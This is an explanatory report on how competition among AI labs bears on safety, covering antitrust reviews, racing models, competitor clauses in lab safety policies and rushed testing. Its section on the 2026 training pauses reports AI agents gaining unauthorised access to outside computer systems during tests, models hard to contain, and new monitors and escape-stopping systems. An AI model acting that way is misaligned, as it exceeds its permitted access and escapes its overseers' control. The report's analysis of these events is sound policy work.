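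The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI, and continued it under the Trump administration. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the agency was still questioning Microsoft's competitors, including about how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software. The FTC had not accused Microsoft of breaking the law.

US agencies have also looked at hire-and-license deals without stopping any of the well-known ones. According to press reports, the FTC asked about Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept in 2024, and the Justice Department examined Google's with Character.AI in 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies use such deals to avoid merger review. By then most of the researchers had worked for their new employers for more than a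 year, and it would have been hard for a court to reverse the hiring.

### Europe's wider set of tools

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also has trouble reviewing acquisitions of small companies. Bologa explains that the Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million. Ten civil society groups have urged European authorities to investigate anyway, because Europe could replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

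A national authority can sometimes pass a smaller deal to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. The Commission approved the deal, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. A win for Nvidia would make it harder for the Commission to examine deals like the Hugging Face one.

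Microsoft's deal with Inflection shows what can happen when an authority lacks that power. The European Commission agreed with the CMA that the deal was a merger, but dropped the case in September 2024 after the EU's highest court limited which deals member states can refer to the Commission. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

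European authorities have acted faster on messaging. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp while it investigated. The Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose a similar temporary order. Meta then offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year if they paid a fee. This is the clearest example of an authority restoring AI rivals' access to users before those rivals had disappeared, although a high fee could still keep out small assistants.

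The EU's Digital Markets Act offers another way around the limits of merger law. It imposes duties on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, without requiring proof that each practice harms competition. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. In January 2026 it began specifying how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data, and whether chatbot companies should qualify for that data. In July 2025 a UK CMA inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using similar powers over the same two cloud services.

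### Should authorities act early or wait?

Supporters of early action point to the internet companies that became dominant while authorities held back. When the FTC launched its study of the AI partnerships in January 2024, Lina Khan, then its chair, warned against tactics that could block the competition that new technologies create. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, whom Bologa cites, argue that market power in AI would harm people by lowering displaced workers' wages and raising the price of AI.

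The search case is strong evidence for this view. Google's exclusive contracts lasted more than a decade, and the final judgment came five years after the lawsuit. Mehta found that even after the trial, no existing rival had taken market share from Google. OpenAI is a smaller example. The CMA did not challenge Microsoft's influence over the company in 2019 and could not do so later, when OpenAI had become important.

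The case for waiting is that the AI market has changed a great deal by itself. Mehta called it "highly competitive", with many new entrants, plenty of capital and constant changes in the lead. Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was helping to "spur entry and competition", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Amazon had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic has since used money and chips from Amazon and Google to overtake OpenAI in revenue. If Google had been forced to sell its stake in Anthropic, other investors might have replaced it, but the Justice Department was right to worry about weakening OpenAI's most promising rival.

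Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that Mehta overestimated the threat from Google's AI rivals, since none had a customer base close to Google's and Google was already adding AI to every product it owned. This argument is stronger for distribution than for models. ChatGPT has stayed ahead of Gemini among consumers, but a smaller assistant without OpenAI's fame may never get to compete if phone makers and messaging apps shut it out.

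Waiting is therefore easier to defend for investments in labs than for control of chips, clouds and routes to users, because the lead among labs keeps changing while the dominant chip and cloud companies have stayed the same. The case for waiting also depends on how easily an intervention can be reversed. An authority can later lift a mistaken ban on an exclusive contract, but a forced sale is hard to reverse. Giving advance notice of investments would have been little burden on Google, and authorities would have learned about a side letter sooner than eighteen months after Google and Anthropic signed it.

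## When would competition lead a lab to take more risk?

Competition authorities mostly ask whether customers have enough choice and pay fair prices. A market could offer both and still be dangerous if each lab tests its models less thoroughly because it expects its rivals to do the same. Whether this race to the bottom happens depends mainly on how much a lab gains from moving faster, how much a disaster would harm it, and what it expects the other labs to do.

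### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs are racing to build AGI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each lab can be careful or fast. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 10% chance. If there is a disaster, the winner gets no prize and both labs lose *D*, whichever lab caused it. If both labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

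A lab's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning without a disaster, minus *D* times the overall chance of disaster.

| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.02*D* = 49 − 0.02*D* | 47.0 |
| Fast | Careful | 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 − 0.084*D* = 72 − 0.084*D* | 63.6 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.084*D* = 19.6 − 0.084*D* | 11.2 |
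| Fast | Fast | 0.5 × 0.90 × 100 − 0.10*D* = 45 − 0.10*D* | 35.0 |

When *D* is 100, each lab does better by going fast, whatever the other does. Against a careful rival it gets 63.6 instead of 47, and against a fast rival it gets 35 instead of 11.2. So both go fast and get 35, although each could have had 47, with a fifth of the risk, if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Care becomes the better choice if a disaster would be bad enough. If the rival is careful, this happens when 49 − 0.02*D* is greater than 72 − 0.084*D*, which means *D* is above about 360. If the rival is fast, it happens when 19.6 − 0.084*D* is greater than 45 − 0.10*D*, which means *D* is above about 1,590.

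When *D* is between 360 and 1,590, each lab wants to do whatever the other does. At *D* = 500, a lab should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 66% likely to be careful. At *D* = 1,000, a 19% chance is enough. Two labs that fear a disaster and would prefer to be careful can therefore still end up racing, because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

They also need similar beliefs about the danger. If one lab thinks a fast winner has only a 4% chance of causing a disaster, it will go fast against a careful rival unless *D* is above about 1,740. The more worried lab then faces a fast rival and may go fast too.

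The threshold against a fast rival is so high because one lab's caution reduces the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8.4%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect any competitor's decision, so they race however large it is. This requires disaster to be about equally likely whichever lab gets there first. If a lab's own care makes a real difference to the risk, a larger *D* does discourage racing.

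### Why other industries don't skip safety tests

Racing in the game is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in 2019 while working at OpenAI, applies this idea to AI companies. It lists five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the game. Cooperation is easier when both labs do well by being careful (47), a careful lab with a fast rival doesn't lose too much (11.2), a lone fast lab doesn't gain too much (63.6), and a race would be bad for both (35).

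Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market first, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers have trouble judging the safety of a complex model, many of the people it harms may not be customers, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules.

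Bankruptcy also limits how much a company worries about a very large disaster, because the company can't pay more than it has. If the prize is worth much more than the company is today, financial losses alone may never make *D* several times as large as the prize. The people who run a lab may still care about a disaster for other reasons, including their own survival.

The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not in AI. Companies can face the same pressure to cut corners even if there is no finish line and they compete indefinitely to stay a few months ahead.

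*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. This matters most when *D* is in the game's middle range. A lab that speeds up because it distrusts its rival gives the rival a good reason to speed up too, which may cause the race the lab feared.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses any safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

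A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The variable *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them (higher *n*), when they mind losing more (higher *e*), or when capability matters less compared with cutting corners (lower *µ*).

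The formulas give the following chances of disaster for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in these examples. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to compensate, and one that knows a rival is close has a reason to take risks to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between teams makes the race less dangerous, cutting the two-team figures from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%.

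Adding teams reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and winning depends much more on capability than on skipping precautions. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to skip them.

The conclusion about information is less robust than the one about enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information is usually safer than private information in a race between states. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. The second effect makes public information more dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the race. So publishing information about labs' capabilities could reduce risk or increase it, depending on how close the labs are.

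### When a competitor is behind

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. In their draft model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

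A state that is far behind waits, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A state that is somewhat behind may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the shared risk falls. When enmity is lower, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up, and the risk is higher when the states are tied than when one is behind.

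Frontier labs are often only months apart, so a lab in second or third place may well be close enough to the leader to take more risk. The model would apply less well if that lab expected another chance with its next release.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simplified race and found that being behind led them to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave language models a game in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1 at a cost, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 and increases its risk of a setback. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. The first experiment is evidence that falling behind tempts people to take more risk, but neither shows how a company with a board, safety staff and customers would behave.

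Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, two competing states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% both can be more cautious. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall risk, because the states would deploy the dangerous technology more often. Below 17%, neither state is holding back, so further improvements do reduce the overall risk.

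### The number of labs and the size of the prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. If the market is above a critical size, firms in the model keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

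The two-lab game helps explain how a lab's leaders can believe that the race is bad for everyone and still rationally take part. At *D* = 500, two fast labs each expect to lose 5. A lab that quit would expect to lose 10 even if the remaining lab then became careful, because it would still face a 2% chance of disaster and could no longer win the prize.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer in some markets and more dangerous in others. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can let them pursue both safety and speed. Limits on compute could therefore make AI less safe in some markets.

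In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how racing affects the speed and risk of AI development. The model runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

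Each month of delay gives safety research more time, but a racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, the sensitivity *κ* is how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the minimum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, it falls to 0.25%, because no lab falls behind by delaying and the labs take all of the danger into account, instead of a third each.

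A racing lab therefore hurries mainly because it is competing for the prize. The chance of catastrophe is 75% with three labs, 53% with two and 81% with four. With three labs, halving *κ* reduces the chance to 49%.

The direction of Gan's results is much more reliable than the exact figures. He takes the 75% racing risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets *κ* to produce that risk. In his model, revenue from customers doesn't affect the labs' choices, and the common rule nearly stops capability research, leaving it 0.06% of their compute. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the rule still reduces it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

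Bueno de Mesquita and Gan differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. According to UChicago Harris's report on Bueno de Mesquita's work, a credible commitment to safety should lead competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's main example, a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on its rivals, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond by speeding up. Even if one lab slows to the level set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% of the one the common rule achieves.

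### Restraint that rivals can observe

Labs might also slow down without a binding rule if each can see what the others are doing and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

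The result depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent restraint fails because either firm does better by racing.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint can be stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint can be stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't.

For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a careful firm can advance almost as fast as a reckless one. Stafford and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which a safer technology tempts competitors to use it too early. Safety research probably has both effects, and is most helpful when it lets a lab keep improving its models while staying careful.

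In the middle range, each firm can stay careful because it knows breaking away would start a race. This threat works only if the other firm notices in time. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a longer delay between developing a model and releasing it lets a firm build a bigger secret lead, and that in part of the middle range firms stay careful only if the delay is short enough. Labs' use of unreleased models is therefore a serious obstacle to informal restraint. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information is dangerous partly because teams make a single choice and can't reward or punish one another later.

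### What would make caution pay?

Competition does not necessarily make labs reckless. The table changes one assumption at a time in the two-lab game and shows the approximate loss from a disaster above which a lab does better by being careful.

| Version of the game | If the rival is careful | Whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 1,590 |
| Customers abandon a fast winner 25% of the time | 78 | 880 |
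| The lab that causes a disaster loses three times as much as its rival | 113 | 235 |
| A fast lab beats a careful one 55% of the time, not 80% | 11 | 25 |
| The winner gets 60 and the loser 40 | 32 | 280 |

Customers can punish carelessness if they find out about it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams that ignore safety earn nothing from the market if someone exposes them. A bank may well leave a supplier whose model leaks its data. But customers are less likely to notice that a lab skipped a test for a danger that has not yet appeared, so they encourage labs to prevent leaks much more than to run such tests.

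Liability discourages risk better than a shared loss does because a lab can avoid most of it by being careful, even if its rival is not. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) calculate that a single firm's share of the cost of harm should equal its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, it should pay for half the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. With two firms, even the right level of liability may not prevent an early release, since each may still hurry to take customers from the other. Courts would also struggle to collect damages after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the lab.

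Safety work that improves the product has the largest effect in the table, because a careful lab gives up little speed by doing it. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and also made chatbots more useful. Labs have a commercial reason to do this kind of work, but much less reason to delay a model for months to look for a rare, catastrophic failure.

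A secure lead can also give a lab time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every lab's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to complete safety. If *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 30%, and a lead of 1 gives complete safety. The lead has to be large enough to discourage the second-placed lab, since Stafford and colleagues show that a capable competitor may respond to a moderate lead by taking more risk.

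A lab's willingness to take risks depends partly on how much it expects to lose by coming second. It has less to lose if it expects several companies to be profitable. Labs that expect AI self-improvement to widen an early lead have the strongest reason to hurry.

Gan considers a more drastic way to remove the advantage of being first, which is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could also use the published research.

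Competition can make firms too slow to release a technology. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms can test a technology privately or release it and learn from what happens. If private tests are poor and the firms' technologies are similar, each may prefer to wait and see whether the other's release is safe. A large advantage to releasing first makes an early race more likely. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither releases early.

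## What does the record show about competitive pressure and safety?

Theoretical models of an AI race can show how competition might make a lab careless, but not whether it has. The most convincing evidence would be a lab's admission that it weakened a safeguard because of a rival. Labs have come close to this in their written policies, which make some safety promises depend on what competitors do. Employees' accounts that link a hurried test to a rival's launch are weaker evidence, since most are anonymous. A late report or a failed safeguard proves little by itself, because a lab with no competitors could be just as disorganised.

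### Rivals in the labs' safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. All three policies allow the company to take its competitors' safeguards into account.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

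Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, although OpenAI could easily stay ahead of a rival with hardly any safeguards. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever rivals do. It presents more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we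 cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

No other document ties a weaker safety promise to rivals so directly. But the change concerns future safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company lowered no existing safeguard. They also found that the old promise always had conditions. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the next version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without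 equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest standards of security against theft are not yet achievable.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the detailed risk reports Anthropic added.

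The July version sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team.

| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safeguards | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Any | To delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| No clear lead | All strong | To match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
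| No clear lead | Some weak | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes when a lab has the most reason to race. That situation already matters because Anthropic designed its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research to match its definition of a highly capable model, and declared in November that it had met that threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company consider other public models when deciding whether a model that criminals could misuse is safe enough to release. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, calls the update an improvement but criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

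Google's reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little danger. But if two labs' models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the second raises the total chance of an escape from 1% to almost 2%. Google's framework is consistent with this distinction. It does not list rivals' models among the considerations for deploying a system that can automate AI research, although it lets Google compare its protection against theft with that of similar models.

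### Testing time and late safety documents

The most specific report of a rushed test concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to the *Washington Post*, safety staff had about a week for their tests, and the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and OpenAI launched the day before it began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

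A year later, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had found that some testers got only a few days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI says in its defence that it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests that can keep up. This is partly convincing, since a small update needs less testing than a new model. But automated tests are best at finding problems people already expect, and the two-month delay with GPT-4 suggests that unexpected ones can take time to find.

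Frequent testing can get in the way of better testing. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to focus on running tests at the expense of improving them. The change made sense for safety, but it would also have helped a company that wanted to release models quickly.

Labs have also published safety documents late. OpenAI released GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after the model's release. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. A lab may have done the tests and been slow to write them up, so the link to competition is mostly inferred.

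Rivalry is more firmly linked to what labs leave out of their documents. Anthropic cited the risk of helping other developers when it removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research. This secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, but it may also slow the race, so it doesn't simply put profit ahead of safety. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

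### The defence contract

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department is the best public example of a lab losing business to a rival over a restriction. In January 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported that Anthropic did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons targeting or domestic surveillance. The department wanted those limits removed before it would agree to a $200 million contract.

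Anthropic refused the Defence Department's demand that its models be available for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label it a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" demand but said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman later conceded that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added stronger wording on surveillance.

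Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The $200 million was about 4% of its first-quarter revenue, and its revenue more than doubled the next quarter. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days, which suggests some consumers approved. The supply-chain label was a greater threat because it could have driven away many other customers, and Anthropic sued to overturn it.

The pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, but OpenAI's willingness to sell made it easier for the department to reject Anthropic's terms. Unless OpenAI's limits turn out to be as strict as Anthropic's in practice, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the military. A lab with no rivals would have had more bargaining power, although the government could still have tried to force it to comply.

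### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and each knew its customers could switch to the other.

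Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. It made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every token a model produces, should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% more compute. With a fixed number of chips, a training run that used to take 60 days would take 72. That is a significant delay when the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed one.

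OpenAI has since applied its strictest rules to a product. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards for release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

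In April, before the pause, Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that stops a task if a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which no lab will slow down unless its rivals do. The labs gave up time and compute, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI was evidently able to bear it. By mid-November a version of Astra ranked second on the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had grown by nearly half.

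But the labs paused only after something had gone wrong in public, when carrying on might also have alarmed customers, regulators and investors. Because both stopped within weeks of each other, neither fell far behind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow frontier development unilaterally, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. So the pauses are good evidence that a lab will stop for a few weeks after an accident, but weak evidence that it would stop for months over a danger that had not yet appeared.

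### Models that labs have held back

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which started one. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and OpenAI still has far more consumer users. Holding Claude back probably hurt Anthropic commercially and delayed the race by a few months at most.

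In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The decision is weak evidence of how much the company would give up for safety, because it was relatively easy commercially. Anthropic could still use the model itself, and those organisations could use it to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources for Axios, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some sources said those models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

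An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

The report is strong evidence that people who know the models are alarmed, but its sources are anonymous, and their fear that executives will put profit first is about decisions not yet made. Keeping a model private would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow a race in which labs use their best models to build better ones. The lab would still have a stronger research tool than any that outsiders could examine.

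### Does the race to the top work?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can weaken safety, but thinks a lab can also use market forces to improve it. His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

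The evidence for this is largely Amodei's own account, but it is plausible, given how many more engineers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about its safety practices, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

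The best test is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other nine published theirs after a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised governments they would do so. Anthropic's example probably influenced the first few policies and the form of the rest, but much of the later spread was due to governments.

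Laws now play a larger role in labs' safety practices. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily took part in the outside assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the AI agents they use internally.

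Weaker practices can spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own competitor clause six months later. There is no proof that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but labs that watch one another for good ideas will also notice when a competitor loosens its own rules.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic encourages rivals to adopt its safety practices but, by building leading models, also encourages them to build stronger ones faster. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and because a lab can influence others without leading. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field and agrees that a lab can influence others without leading, but he thinks a leading lab has more influence.

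The timing supports Mowshowitz on this point. When OpenAI and Google adopted their first safety policies, Anthropic was much smaller than either, and its models had trailed GPT-4 for most of the period. Since becoming the leader in revenue, Anthropic has given its rivals a strong reason to spend more, as OpenAI's large third-quarter loss suggests.

Amodei's best reply is that a lab far from the frontier could not study the most dangerous models or attract the people who want to make them safe. That justifies staying close to the frontier, but not necessarily being first. He also says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that it is not always obvious when the company had a choice.

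### What outside reviewers found

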